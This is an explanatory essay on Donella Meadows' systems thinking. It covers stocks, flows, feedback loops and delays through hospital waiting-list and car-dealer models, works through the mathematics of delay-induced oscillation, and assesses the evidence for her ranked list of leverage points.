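# Donella Meadows on feedback loops and leverage points, and their use in analysing institutions

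## Where the ideas came from and what the terms mean

Donella Meadows (1941–2001) was an American environmental scientist and writer who worked in system dynamics, a method of simulating organisations, economies and populations by computer. She taught that much of the behaviour of a company, agency or economy comes from how its parts affect one another over time, and that changing that behaviour requires changing those connections. She is best known for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the introductory book *Thinking in Systems*, and a ranked list of twelve kinds of place to intervene in a system.

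### Meadows and her book

Before she turned to systems, Meadows took a chemistry degree at Carleton College in 1963 and a doctorate in biophysics at Harvard in 1968, according to her Carleton obituary, *Donella (Hager) Meadows ’63* (Webb 2001). Her own account of what came next is in the memorial newsletter of the Balaton Group (2001), a network of sustainability researchers that she helped to found. She and her husband, Dennis Meadows, drove a Land Rover from England to Sri Lanka and back, and what they saw on the way set them arguing about the causes of poverty and soil erosion. He had just finished a doctorate at MIT, where he had studied with Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics.

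Meadows and her husband, Dennis, got home in the summer of 1970. The Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, officials and scientists, was about to visit Forrester to find out whether a computer could model the world's problems. Meadows put off a fellowship on haemoglobin chemistry to sit in on the seminar, then resigned the fellowship and joined the project. She worked unpaid to avoid a charge of nepotism, because Dennis was the director. She admitted that MIT would probably never have hired her anyway, since she had learned all her system dynamics on the Land Rover trip and in the seminar.

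At a meeting near Ottawa in 1971, Jay Forrester told the Club of Rome that growth against physical limits was causing the problems on its list. The members listened politely but kept proposing growth as the solution. Frustrated, the MIT team asked Meadows to explain the point properly in writing. After many drafts, her paper became *The Limits to Growth*, which drew on a computer model of world population and industry and sold more than 9 million copies. She moved to Dartmouth College in 1972 and taught there until she died.

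Dartmouth's library holds an incomplete draft of *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 1993), dated January of that year, with comments by John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT. Copies of the manuscript circulated informally for years. After Meadows died suddenly, her colleague Diana Wright edited and restructured it for publication in 2008, keeping many of the examples from the early 1990s. A British edition followed in 2009. The book is a teaching text, with the equations in an appendix, and most of its stories about institutions illustrate a point without testing it. Meadows (2009) warned readers that the book, like all books, was "biased and incomplete".

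### Stocks, flows and loops in a waiting list

A system is a set of connected parts that together produce their own pattern of behaviour over time. A hospital is a system because closing two operating theatres changes the wards, the clinics and the waiting list. Adding or removing sand on a road leaves just sand on a road, so the sand is not a system.

The waiting list is a stock, an accumulated amount that someone can count at a given moment. Flows are the rates at which a stock fills and drains. Referrals flow into the list, and treatments flow out, along with patients who die, pay for private care or give up. Mansfield (2026), in *NHS waiting list rises for sixth month in a row*, reported 714,218 patient pathways awaiting treatment in Wales in August 2026 and 721,370 in September. (Some patients are waiting for more than one thing, so the September figure covers about 563,500 people.)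 The stock rose by 7,152, or 1%, because inflow exceeded outflow by that amount. The same rise could have come from more referrals, fewer treatments, or a fall in both in which treatments fell further.

A hypothetical hospital has 3,000 people on its waiting list, receives 100 referrals a week and treats 100 patients a week in order of arrival. The list stays at 3,000 although the people on it keep changing, which Meadows calls dynamic equilibrium, and a new patient waits 30 weeks. If referrals rise to 110 a week, the list grows by ten in the first week, which hardly anyone would notice. After a year it stands at 3,520 and a new patient waits about 35 weeks. Stocks, such as this list, usually change slowly even when flows change overnight. They also do not go back by themselves, so if referrals return to 100 a week, the list stays at 3,520.

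A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects its own inflow or outflow. Suppose the hospital, again with 3,000 patients waiting and 100 referrals a week, adopts an 18-week limit on waits. At 100 treatments a week, that means cutting the list to 1,800, a gap of 1,200. Each week managers add enough clinics to close 5% of the remaining gap: 60 extra patients in the first week, 57 in the second, 54 in the third. After fourteen weeks about half the gap is gone, and progress keeps slowing as the list nears 1,800. This is a balancing loop, which moves a stock towards a goal or holds it there. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature along the same curve, without anyone controlling it.

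Real balancing loops can miss their goals for years. England's standard is that 92% of patients should start treatment within 18 weeks. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reported that only about 65% of waits were under 18 weeks and that the NHS had not met the standard for around a decade. The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examined whether the NHS would meet the standard again by July 2029, as the government had pledged. According to Kirby, if recent trends continue, 92% of patients will be treated within 35 weeks by then, about twice the target, partly because referrals are rising. Meadows writes that such loops usually fail because information arrives late or in the wrong place, or because the response is too weak, too slow or short of resources. England's goal is explicit and its figures are public, so the more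 likely problem is that the response is too weak for the number of patients being referred.

Reinforcing loops amplify change in whichever direction it began. If a hospital's long waiting list wears staff down until some resign, the hospital treats fewer patients, the list grows, and more staff leave. If the list starts to fall, the same loop helps the hospital, because lighter workloads keep staff in their jobs and the list falls further.

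The remaining term is delay, the time between a change and when people notice it, when they respond, or when their response takes effect. Wales's September count was reported on 19 November. A health service that decides to train more surgeons will wait years for the first extra operation. Meadows passes on Forrester's rule of thumb for estimating a delay, which was to ask everyone involved how long it was, make a best guess, and multiply by three.

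### Reading a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram shows variables joined by arrows, each with a sign. A plus means that a rise in the cause leaves the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall leaves it lower. A minus means the reverse. For example, the arrow from treatments to the waiting list takes a minus because more treatments leave the list shorter than it would otherwise have been, but the list can still grow in a month of record treatment if referrals grow faster.

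Three loops that might run through the hospital's list look like this when written out in a line:

| Loop | Causes and signs | Minus signs | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra clinics | waiting list →(+) gap above target →(+) extra clinics →(+) treatments →(−) waiting list | 1 | Balancing |
| Staff losses | waiting list →(+) workload →(+) resignations →(−) staff →(+) treatments →(−) waiting list | 2 | Reinforcing |
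| Discouraged referrals | waiting list →(+) expected wait →(−) referrals →(+) waiting list | 1 | Balancing |

Sterman's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, published in The Systems Thinker, explains two ways to classify a loop. The faster way is to count the minus signs. The loop is balancing if the number is odd and reinforcing if it is even (including zero). This works because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, so two cancel out. But it is easy to mislabel an arrow or miscount, so Sterman prefers to trace a small change around the loop. In the staff-losses row, if the patient list grows, workload rises, resignations rise, staff numbers fall, treatments fall, and the list grows further. The loop is reinforcing because the initial increase leads to another increase.

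Nobody designed the discouraged-referrals loop. If family doctors refer fewer patients when hospital waits are long, they will also refer more when waits shorten, which will undo some of the hospital's progress.

Sometimes either sign seems right for an arrow. Overtime raises the number of treatments this month but may lower it next year by exhausting staff. In such cases, Sterman advises looking for two separate causal paths and drawing both. He also recommends including the goal of a balancing loop in the diagram as a variable, because people then ask who chose the 18-week goal and what might make them change it.

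Meadows drew stocks as boxes and flows as pipes with taps, and marked each loop B or R, without plus or minus signs. Her diagrams distinguish stocks from flows more clearly than the simpler kind. Neither kind shows how strong a loop is, so we cannot tell from the table above whether extra clinics will outweigh resignations. Each arrow is a hypothesis about cause, and those in the table are guesses until someone checks them. Sterman points out that ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but an arrow from ice-cream sales to murders would wrongly imply that banning ice cream would reduce murders.

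### The Slinky

Meadows liked to open her teaching with a Slinky, a loose toy spring. She rested it on one palm, gripped it from above with the other hand, and pulled the lower hand away. The bottom of the spring dropped and bounced. When she asked what made it do that, her students said it was her hand. She then did the same thing with the Slinky's box, which just hung there, to show that the bouncing came from the spring itself.

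Meadows concluded that the hand released behaviour "latent within the structure of the spring". The experiment is sound. She kept the outside event the same, changed the object and got a different result, which shows that the event alone cannot explain the bounce. The event still matters, since the spring sat still until she moved her hand. The experiment also doesn't show how much of an institution's behaviour comes from inside. Meadows moves quickly from the toy to the claims that political leaders do not cause recessions and that competitors rarely cause a company's loss of market share. She qualifies these with "to a large extent" and "at least in part", and grants that people have beaten some serious problems, including smallpox, by going after an outside agent.

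A hospital example would be a flu season that hits two hospitals, one with spare beds and one that is always full. The full hospital cancels operations and its waiting list jumps. Reporters blame the flu, but the lack of spare beds explains why this hospital's list jumped and the other's didn't.

Meadows separates three levels of explanation: events, such as a bad month; behaviour, such as six months of rising numbers; and structure, the stocks, flows and loops that generate the rise. She thought most commentary stopped at events and most economic forecasting at behaviour. She used a heated room to show the limits of such forecasting. Someone with enough records of heat entering and leaving the room could fit an equation to them and predict tomorrow's temperature quite well. The equation would no longer predict well if somebody opened a window, because it describes how the flows moved together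 under one structure. For the same reason, it doesn't help a person who wants to change that structure.

### Bounded rationality

Meadows uses bounded rationality, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, to explain how people behave within a system. By this she means that people make quite reasonable decisions based on the information they have, which is incomplete, late, and worst about distant parts of the system. Fishermen, for example, do not know how many fish there are or what the other boats will catch that day. Each one with a mortgage on the boat has good reason to go out, but together they destroy the fishery.

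The same thing can easily happen in a hospital. The family doctor refers a patient who might need surgery, because missing a serious illness is worse than adding one name to the waiting list. The finance director refuses weekend overtime, because finance directors are responsible for the budget. A surgeon takes the urgent cases first. None of these decisions seems foolish, but the waiting list still gets longer.

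Meadows concludes from this that replacing a person in such a position is unlikely to change much, because the newcomer will meet the same information, incentives and pressures. Her evidence is mostly classroom games in which students playing fishermen overfished, and she gives no figures for them. She also uses the term for a second idea, that people misjudge risks, give too much weight to recent events and shut out news they dislike. People can make these errors even with perfect information, so the distinction affects which remedies will work. Showing family doctors the current wait might help if they refer patients without knowing it, but would help much less if they see the number and discount it.

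### Three claims and the evidence they need

Three claims run through all this, and they can stand or fall separately.

One claim is that structure drives behaviour. A simulation can show that a given set of loops is enough to produce a growing list, for example, but other sets of loops might produce it too. Stronger evidence would come from putting different people into the same structure in a laboratory and finding that they behave alike, or from changing the structure of a working organisation and finding that its behaviour changes relative to a comparison group. The claim would be weaker if models matched history only when their builders added outside events, or if some people did well in a structure where most did badly.

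Meadows also holds that a few structures, which she calls system traps, recur across institutions and cause the same kinds of trouble in each. She says that one week of the *International Herald Tribune* gave her an example of every trap in her book. The traps may be common, or their descriptions may be loose enough to fit most bad news. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to identify the loops from an organisation's records before looking at its outcomes, check that independent analysts find the same loops, and count the organisations that have the structure and do fine.

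The boldest claim is that kinds of intervention have a known order of effectiveness, so that changing a system's goals generally does more than changing its budgets. Testing this requires trying several kinds of intervention on comparable systems, using the same measure of results and accounting for the effort each took. A huge budget increase might have more effect than a weak change of goal, but that would reveal little about which kind of change is generally more effective. Randomised trials would be the best source of evidence, but Sterman warns in The Systems Thinker that controlled experiments on social systems are "difficult, rare, and often impossible". Most of the evidence for the ranking therefore has to come from computer models, where an analyst can change one thing at a time, and from comparisons of real cases, where this is rarely possible.

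## What small models show about feedback and delay

A model with one stock and two loops is small enough to work through on paper, so a reader can see exactly why it behaves as it does. Meadows devotes a chapter of *Thinking in Systems* to models of about this size. Her model of an economy's machines shows what it means for one loop to dominate another. Her model of a car dealer shows how delay affects a balancing loop, with a result that surprises most people.

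### Machines that pay for more machines

The economy starts with 100 units of capital, meaning factories and equipment. Each year this capital produces output equal to a third of the stock, and its owners reinvest 20% of that output, which adds 6.67% to the stock. More capital means more output and more investment, so this is a reinforcing loop. Capital also wears out. If it lasts 20 years on average, 5% of the stock is lost each year. A larger stock loses more, so this is a balancing loop.

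Investment adds 6.67 units to the initial stock of 100 in the first year. If machines last 10 years, 10 units wear out that year, so the stock shrinks by 3.33% a year and falls to about 18 units after 50 years. If they last 15 years, losses equal investment and the stock stays at 100. If they last 20 years, only 5 units wear out in the first year, so the stock grows by 1.67% a year and reaches about 229 after 50 years. For any lifetime L, the stock after 50 years is 100 × (1 + 1/15 − 1/L)^50.

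These three economies have the same loops and differ only in the strength of one. Meadows says that the stronger loop dominates and so determines behaviour. Richardson, in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, makes this precise by looking at how a stock's net flow changes when one unit is added to the stock. With 20-year machines, an extra unit brings in 0.067 a year and loses 0.05, so the net flow rises and the reinforcing loop dominates. With 10-year machines, it still brings in 0.067 but loses 0.1, so the net flow falls and the balancing loop dominates.

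*Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019) uses percentages instead, and counts a loop as dominant over a period if it accounts for at least half of the change in behaviour. By this measure, the investment loop accounts for about 57% of the change when machines last 20 years and 40% when they last 10. There are several other measures, and Hayward and Roach suggest in *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods* that modellers have been slow to adopt them partly because the numbers are hard to interpret.

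In the model, slowing an outflow can raise growth as much as increasing an inflow. The 15-year economy would grow by 1.67% a year if the reinvested share rose from 20% to 25%, or if the share stayed at 20% and machines lasted 20 years. The second option leaves people more to consume, but a government that thinks of growth only as investment may never consider it.

Meadows also points out that a population has the same structure, with births in place of investment and deaths in place of wear. In 2007 the world had about 21 births and 9 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, which would double the population in about 58 years if the rates held. She treats this likeness as a central insight of systems theory. The likeness is mathematically certain because the two equations are the same. Its usefulness for real populations and economies depends on whether their rates stay constant, and she says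 they rarely do.

### Limits to growth

With fixed percentages, dominance cannot shift from one loop to the other. The 20-year economy keeps growing at 1.67% a year unless someone changes a number in the model. Dominance can shift without outside changes only if the strength of a loop depends on the stock. Suppose machines become less productive as they accumulate, because there are too few workers to run them. Growth then stops when output per unit of capital has fallen from a third to a quarter. At that point investment, which is 20% of output, equals 5% of capital, just enough to replace what wears out.

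If productivity falls in a straight line, the yearly increase in capital is largest halfway to the ceiling and shrinks after that. By Richardson's test, dominance shifts to the balancing side at that halfway point. Meadows writes as if the shift happened at the ceiling, where inflow and outflow are equal and neither loop dominates. Richardson's version is more useful as a warning, because a company can pass the halfway point in the year of its best growth ever.

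This structure, in which a reinforcing loop drives growth and a balancing loop eventually restrains it, is known in system dynamics as the limits to growth archetype. Meadows argues that every growing physical thing must have it, because nothing physical can grow for ever in a finite space. Her argument is hard to dispute, but it does not show when the limit will take effect or how growth will end. She builds two slightly larger models to address those questions.

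One model describes an oil company whose field would last 200 years at the first year's rate of extraction. The company expands its wells and refineries by 5% a year, and extraction peaks after only about 40 years. Compound growth accounts for most of the difference. Even if the last barrel were as easy to reach as the first, extraction growing at 5% a year would empty the field in 49 years. Doubling the size of the field delays the peak by only about 14 years, which is how long extraction takes to double at that rate.

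In this model, a higher oil price pays for more drilling, so the company's capital stock climbs higher but still falls eventually. Meadows gets this result by assuming that buyers do not cut back as the price rises. An economist would object that expensive oil makes people insulate houses and buy electric cars. This would add another balancing loop, and the model gives no estimate of how strong that loop would be.

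The other model is a fishery, where the fish replace themselves. Scarce fish cost more to catch, so profits fall and owners stop buying boats. With inefficient boats, the fleet grows a little too large and then settles at a catch it can keep up indefinitely. With slightly better boats, fleet and fish rise and fall in long cycles. With better boats still, both collapse. Efficient boats cause collapse because they can still catch fish profitably when few are left, and in this model only falling profits stop investment. Whether the fishery settles or collapses therefore depends on how quickly and strongly the balancing loop responds before the fish are too few to recover, not on the limit itself.

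A herd that outgrows its food supply can also destroy some of that supply, so that the land supports fewer animals than before. The textbook *Systems Thinking* uses the example of the mule deer of the Kaibab plateau in Arizona, which became a protected herd in 1906. In the book's account, the deer multiplied, stripped the forest they fed on, and then crashed in number.

A regulator could cap the catch in a fishery without waiting for profits to fall, but fish counts are always somewhat out of date. *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting* (Lawson and Braverman, 2022) models a population that grows between harvests, with each catch set as a share of the population at an earlier harvest. The age of the count doesn't change the best possible yield, but it can make that yield unsustainable. When the count is two or more harvests old, the delay can make the population unstable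 even if the quota is right on average. In some simulations the population dies out within a finite time, whereas models without the delay show a gradual decline.

### The car dealer

Meadows' car dealer has the same problem in a simpler setting. The dealer sells 20 cars a day and likes to keep ten days' worth, or 200 cars, on the lot. Demand then rises to 22 a day and stays there, so she now wants 220. If she saw the change at once and the factory delivered at once, the number of cars on the lot would rise smoothly to 220.

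The car dealer faces three delays. She averages sales over the past five days so that she won't react to a blip. For the same reason, each day she orders that average plus only a third of the gap between the cars she wants and the cars she has, which gives a response delay of three days. The factory then takes five days to deliver.

If the dealer left sales out of that rule and ordered only a third of the gap, her orders would not match sales of 22 cars a day until the lot was 66 cars short. The stock would settle at that shortage, if it settled at all. Meadows' model of a heated room also settles short of its target. With the thermostat at 18°C and 10°C outside, the room levels off at about 17.3°C, because the furnace responds only to a gap and heat keeps leaking out.

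Day 0 is the day demand rises to 22 cars a day, and it stays at that level throughout. Calculated day by day from the dealer's equations, the number of cars on the lot still swings widely. It falls to 190 by day 6, rises to 258 by day 16, which is far more than she wants, and drops to 173 by day 27.

On day 6, the lot is 30 cars short of 220, but the dealer already has 33 more cars on order than she needs to replace sales, enough to close the gap. Her rule is based only on the number of cars on the lot, so she orders another 10 extra that day and about 25 more over the next four days. These cars overfill the lot the following week. She then cuts her orders to less than half of sales, and that mistake also takes five days to show up.

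She would naturally want to speed up. The table gives the results for four response delays, with everything else the same. The lows and highs come from the day-by-day calculation, and the last two columns come from the continuous equation explained below.

| Response delay | First low | Next high | Next low | Length of a cycle | Size of swing after one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
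| 2 days | 190 cars | 282 | 121 | 18 days | 3.3 times as large |
| 3 days | 190 cars | 258 | 173 | 20 days | 1.2 times as large |
| 6 days | 189 cars | 232 | 215 | 26 days | 0.1 times as large |
| 15 days | 188 cars | none | none | none | no swing |

The first low is nearly the same whatever the response delay, because nothing the dealer orders after the rise can arrive for five days. After that, the outcome depends on the response delay. With a two-day delay, she stops ordering for most of a week, then orders more than 70 cars in a day, and the lot eventually cycles between about 120 and 420 cars. The swings stop growing there only because she can't order fewer than zero cars. With a six-day delay, the swings nearly end after one cycle. A fifteen-day delay removes the overshoot, but the shortage lasts longer. On day 14 the lot is still 20 cars short, while with the six-day delay it is back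 to 219.

Meadows' appendix omits the response delay from the formula for the three-day case, which matters to anyone reproducing her graphs. The chapter describes the delay, and the formula for the later runs includes it. Without it, the dealer orders enough to close the whole gap every day, which produces larger swings than any in the table.

### Why a faster response makes the swings grow

Once the dealer's average has caught up with the new rate of sales, her situation reduces to one line of mathematics. Let x be the gap between the cars she wants and the cars she has, r the response delay and T the delivery delay. At any moment she orders enough to replace sales plus x/r. The cars arriving now are those she ordered T days ago, so they exceed sales by the gap as it was then, divided by r. That excess is the speed at which the gap closes:

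rate of change of x at time t = −x(t − T)/r

The factor 1/r is the loop's gain. The gap would shrink smoothly at any gain if deliveries were immediate, like the coffee cooling to room temperature, but the delay makes the dealer correct a gap that no longer exists.

At the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow, the swings stay the same size, as in x = sin(ωt), where ω sets how fast they cycle. The left-hand side of the equation, the rate of change, is then ω cos(ωt), and the right-hand side is −sin(ωt − ωT)/r. If the delay T is a quarter of a cycle, ωT equals π/2 and the right-hand side becomes cos(ωt)/r. The two sides match if ω = 1/r. Together, these conditions give r = 2T/π. For a five-day delivery delay, r is 3.18 days and the cycle lasts 4T, or 20 days.

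A delay of a quarter of a cycle is so disruptive because the dealer places the biggest order when the lot is emptiest, and that order arrives just as the stock gets back to its target, pushing the stock past it. The swings fade if r is longer than 3.18 days, but grow if r is shorter, because each push is then stronger than it would have to be to keep the swings the same size.

Warburton, Disney and colleagues (2004), in *Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"*, derived the same condition for this ordering rule in several ways and got the same 3.18 days from a simulation. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the loop's behaviour depends only on the ratio T/r. The gap closes without swinging when the ratio is at most 1/e (about 0.37), swings but settles when it is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), and swings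 more and more widely when it is above π/2. The dealer's ratio is 1.67 with a three-day response, 2.5 with a two-day response and 0.83 with a six-day response. The growth factors in the table follow from the exact formula in *An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (2024).

The same ratio applies to the hypothetical hospital that clears 5% of its excess waiting list each week, and so has a response delay of 20 weeks. If extra clinics open within about seven weeks of the decision, the list falls to its target and stays there. If they take more than about 31 weeks, the hospital will swing between too many clinics and too few, and each swing will be larger than the last. If a manager demanded that the hospital clear 20% of the excess each week, any delay longer than about eight weeks would cause these growing swings.

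The three-day case is so close to the boundary that its swings can grow or shrink depending on when the model counts an ordered car. A stability condition that Lawson and Braverman quote for models that move in steps puts the threshold at 3.5 days if a car ordered today joins the count six mornings later, and at 2.9 days if it joins after five. The day-by-day figures above use the six-morning convention, which adds about half a day to the delay, so their swings grow somewhat faster than the equation predicts. Whether the three-day swings grow or shrink slightly therefore means little, but the contrast between two days and six holds under either convention.

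### Two other things the dealer could try

In Meadows' story, the dealer first tries to notice changes sooner by averaging sales over two days instead of five. This hardly helps. In the day-by-day calculation, the high falls from 258 cars to 257 and the next low rises from 173 to 174, and in Meadows' own run the result was slightly worse.

This follows from the equation, in which customers buy 22 cars a day whether the lot holds 150 or 250, as long as it isn't empty. Inventory therefore doesn't affect sales or the dealer's average of them, so the perception delay lies outside the loop that oscillates. The delay changes only how the first disturbance reaches that loop. Warburton and colleagues say more generally that the method of forecasting demand doesn't affect whether this kind of system is stable. But if the lot runs empty, or looks so bare that customers go elsewhere, sales do depend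 on inventory, and the dealer's perception of sales becomes part of a loop.

Better or faster information is therefore not always a remedy, and it helps to ask which loop the information belongs to.

The dealer's own order book contains information that would help. Suppose she also compares the cars on order with the number she would normally have on order, and subtracts a fifth of any excess from each day's order. On day 6 of the three-day run, this would cut the 10 extra cars to between three and four. Warburton and colleagues calculate that with this change the swings die out at any response delay above 1.53 days, so they would die out even for the impatient dealer with a two-day delay. If she gives the cars on order more than half the weight she gives the gap on the lot, no delivery delay can make the swings grow. Whether people actually count what they have already ordered is a question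 for laboratory experiments, and one of the better studied in the field.

### From the model to a real dealer

The car-dealer model shows mathematically, without needing data, that a sensible ordering rule and a fixed delivery delay are enough to turn one small change in demand into continuing swings.

A real dealer's inventory may swing for a different reason. Suppose her lot fills and empties every three weeks. The delayed loop could cause that, but so could a manufacturer's discount that comes round every three weeks. Matching a model to the original inventory graph wouldn't show which was the cause, but a change in delivery time could. If the factory started delivering in two and a half days and she still took three days to respond, a cycle caused by the loop should shorten to about 13 days and fade away. A cycle caused by the discount should continue every three weeks.

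Knowing the loops and the average delay isn't enough either. The model assumes that every car takes exactly five days to arrive. Suppose instead that some arrive tomorrow and others in a fortnight, with the same average. The causal loop diagram would look identical, but Riddalls and Bennett (2000) found in *The Stability of Supply Chains* that the two assumptions can lead to opposite behaviour. *BULL-ODE* (2025), a study of machine-learning models of inventory, starts from the simplest equations for a spread-out delay. With a constant correction, the swings in those equations always die out, however aggressive the dealer is. At a three-day response, each cycle is only about 7% as large as the last, whereas with the fixed delay the cycles grow.

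Specialists also get this wrong. In 2002 Riddalls and Bennett published a stability formula for dealers who count goods on order, but Warburton and colleagues noticed that their simulation gave different results. In the cases they checked, the formula set the longest safe delivery delay 25% too low on average.

Some evidence suggests that real firms use rules like the dealer's. Warburton and colleagues report that one company controlled more than 6,000 products with a version of such a rule that counts goods on order, and that commercial production software includes variants of it. *The Dynamic Analysis of a Simplified Centralised Supply Chain and Delay Effects* models Draeger Safety UK, a manufacturer of breathing equipment, and suggests that the firm's own decision practices could generate destructive swings in inventory. A model fitted to one firm makes this explanation more plausible,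 but to confirm it the firm would have to change its ordering rule and see whether the swings went away.

Meadows offers three questions for judging a model: whether the driving factors are likely to behave as assumed, whether the system would respond as modelled if they did, and what drives the driving factors. The dealer model does best on the second question but is weak on the third, because it includes no cause for the 10% rise in demand. That is reasonable for one dealer, since her lot is too small to affect how many people want cars.

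Treating demand as an outside event stops being reasonable when Meadows scales the model up to all the unsold cars in America, because car workers buy cars. She links this inventory to steel mills, jobs and share prices, and concludes that delays in the larger system are the primary cause of business cycles. However, thousands of dealers might swing out of step and largely cancel one another out. She believes that industries pull one another into step, which is possible, but a model of a single car lot can't show it. Her source for the claim is Forrester's much larger model of the American economy, so the claim depends on how good that model is.

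## The twelve leverage points and the case for their order

Meadows calls the car dealer's response time a leverage point because a small change in it made a large difference to how the dealer's stock behaved. The number of days over which the dealer averaged sales was not a leverage point. It took a model to find that out, and nobody has a model of most institutions. Meadows' list of twelve places to intervene is a rough guide for people who have to act without a model. She ranked the places by how much she thought a change in each usually achieves.

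### From nine items to twelve

Meadows was at a meeting about the new global trade regime, which included NAFTA (the agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico), GATT (the older treaty on tariffs) and the World Trade Organization, which took over from GATT. She thought people were inventing a huge new system with no idea how it would behave, and that they proposed to control it with "puny" measures, namely small adjustments to numbers and weak balancing loops. She went to the flip chart and wrote "Places to Intervene in a System" with nine items under it. The list was published in the magazine *Whole Earth* in winter 1997, in an article that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted in 2015. Meadows says it distils decades of modelling by many people, but she cites no study that compared the nine kinds of intervention.

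In 1999 Meadows expanded the list to twelve. *Places to Intervene in a Socio‐Ecological System* (Koskimäki, 2021) reproduces that version. Her book keeps the same order but renames negative and positive loops as balancing and reinforcing loops. The table shows where each item stood in 1997, and its last column gives the four groups that David Abson and colleagues sorted the twelve into in 2017. *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations* describes that grouping in full.

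| Rank | Leverage point | Place in the 1997 article | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Numbers | 9 | Parameters |
| 11 | Buffers | An exception under 8 | Parameters |
| 10 | Stock-and-flow structures | 8 | Parameters |
| 9 | Delays | An exception under 9 | Feedbacks |
| 8 | Balancing loops | 7 | Feedbacks |
| 7 | Reinforcing loops | 6 | Feedbacks |
| 6 | Information flows | 5 | Design |
| 5 | Rules | 4 | Design |
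| 4 | Self-organisation | 3 | Design |
| 3 | Goals | 2 | Intent |
| 2 | Paradigms | 1 | Intent |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | 0 | Intent |

The nine kept their relative order. Delays made the oddest move, from the bottom of the list to a place above physical structure. Meadows' explanation hardly changed, though. In both the article and the book she writes that delays would rank high if people could change them more easily, so she seems to have moved them up by re-sorting the items, not because of a new finding. She also gave a different version of the flip chart in 1999. The two versions differ on material flows and self-organisation, so the original order is itself a little uncertain.

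*Entry Points, Barriers, and Drivers of Transformation Toward Sustainable Organic Food Systems* describes parameters in the fourfold scheme as the mechanical features that policymakers usually adjust, and feedbacks as interactions between elements. Design covers information, rules, power and self-organisation, while intent covers values, goals and the paradigm behind them. Four groups are easier to handle than twelve, but they put unlike things together, such as a tax rate and the layout of a country's roads, which are both parameters. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* keeps Meadows' longer list because other condensed versions may hide such differences.

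### Numbers and physical structure

Numbers set the size of a flow, or how quickly it responds. Taxes, subsidies, pollution standards and the minimum wage are all numbers. Meadows puts them last because changing one adjusts a flow but leaves the system's structure the same. Her example is the American national debt. Congress and the president argue about how much to tax and spend, but the debt had been growing for years under both parties, only at different rates. She puts replacing people here too, for the reason she gives under bounded rationality. In 1997 she guessed that 95% of people's attention goes to numbers, and in the book her guess was "90—no 95, no 99 percent".

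Meadows's evidence that changing numbers achieves little is uneven. She writes that spending more on police doesn't make crime go away, and that after decades of strict standards the air in Los Angeles is less dirty but still not clean. She faults the standards for not eliminating pollution, even though they reduced it. Further up the list, she treats a 30% fall in electricity use as a fine example of leverage, though that was also only a partial reduction.

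She makes a large exception for numbers that gain leverage by setting off something higher on the list, for instance by determining the gain of a reinforcing loop, as interest rates and birth rates do. In the capital model, changing the life of a machine from 10 years to 20 turned decline into growth. Meadows thinks such critical numbers are rare because most systems stay well away from them. She illustrates this with the story of a landlord who agonised over the fair rent until an adviser explained that a wide range of rents would suit both sides. Still, the behaviour of two of the small models in her own book depends on critical numbers. Either such numbers are more common than she says or modellers pick interesting cases, and I'm not sure which, because the list can't settle it.

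A buffer is a stock large enough, compared with its flows, to absorb shocks. This is why lakes flood less often than rivers, and why shops keep inventory rather than depend on the next delivery. A bigger buffer usually steadies a system, but it costs money and slows the response to change, which is why companies invented just-in-time deliveries. Meadows sees plenty of leverage in buffers and ranks them low only because they are usually physical and hard to enlarge.

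Stock-and-flow structure is the physical layout of a system. Hungary's planners laid out its roads so that traffic from one side of the country to the other had to pass through central Budapest, and speed limits and traffic lights can't easily fix the resulting pollution and delays. The leverage is in getting the design right at the start, since rebuilding is usually slow and expensive. There are exceptions, and Meadows praises the energy researcher Amory Lovins and his team, who saved a great deal of energy by straightening bent pipes and widening narrow ones.

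### Delays and feedback loops

The faster a stock is changing, the more a delay matters. A power station takes several years to build and then lasts about thirty, so electricity companies swing between too much capacity and too little. Shortening a delay can also make things worse. Meadows warns that faster information and money transfers in financial markets could cause "wild gyrations", much as the impatient car dealer made her swings worse.

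People can strengthen a balancing loop by monitoring more accurately, responding sooner or responding with more force. One of Meadows' institutional examples is protection for whistleblowers. A loop has to be strong relative to the problem it corrects. A thermostat can keep a house warm on a cold day but not with every window open, and traditional limits on fishing worked until sonar and drift nets let a few boats catch the last fish. Meadows adds that organisations tend to remove emergency loops because these cost money and sit idle most of the time. Removing them saves money immediately, but the damage appears only when conditions become unusual.

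Meadows thinks weakening a reinforcing loop usually does more than strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it. Rich people collect interest, hire accountants and pass on good educations, so wealth brings more wealth. She regards antipoverty programmes as weak balancing loops, and prefers inheritance tax, progressive income tax and good public schools, which weaken the reinforcing loop itself. If the wealthy can persuade the government to drop those measures, the government becomes part of the reinforcing loop.

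Meadows ranks growth rates above delays because slower growth gives every balancing loop more time to work. If a stock grows by 5% a year and regulators take ten years to respond, it will be 63% larger by the time they act. Halving either the growth rate or the delay cuts that to 28%, so growth is the better leverage point only if it is easier to reduce than the delay. Meadows believes it usually is, though this may not hold for a government trying to slow its own economy.

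### Information flows

Changing an information flow means giving people information they didn't have, or cutting off information they did. Meadows ranks this above strengthening a feedback loop because it can create a loop where there was none. Her favourite example is a Dutch housing development in which some houses had the electricity meter in the basement and others in the front hall. She says the houses were otherwise the same, but those with the meter in the hall used 30% less electricity. People who pass a spinning meter several times a day have a reason to check what is switched on. Moving a meter is much cheaper than insulating a house.

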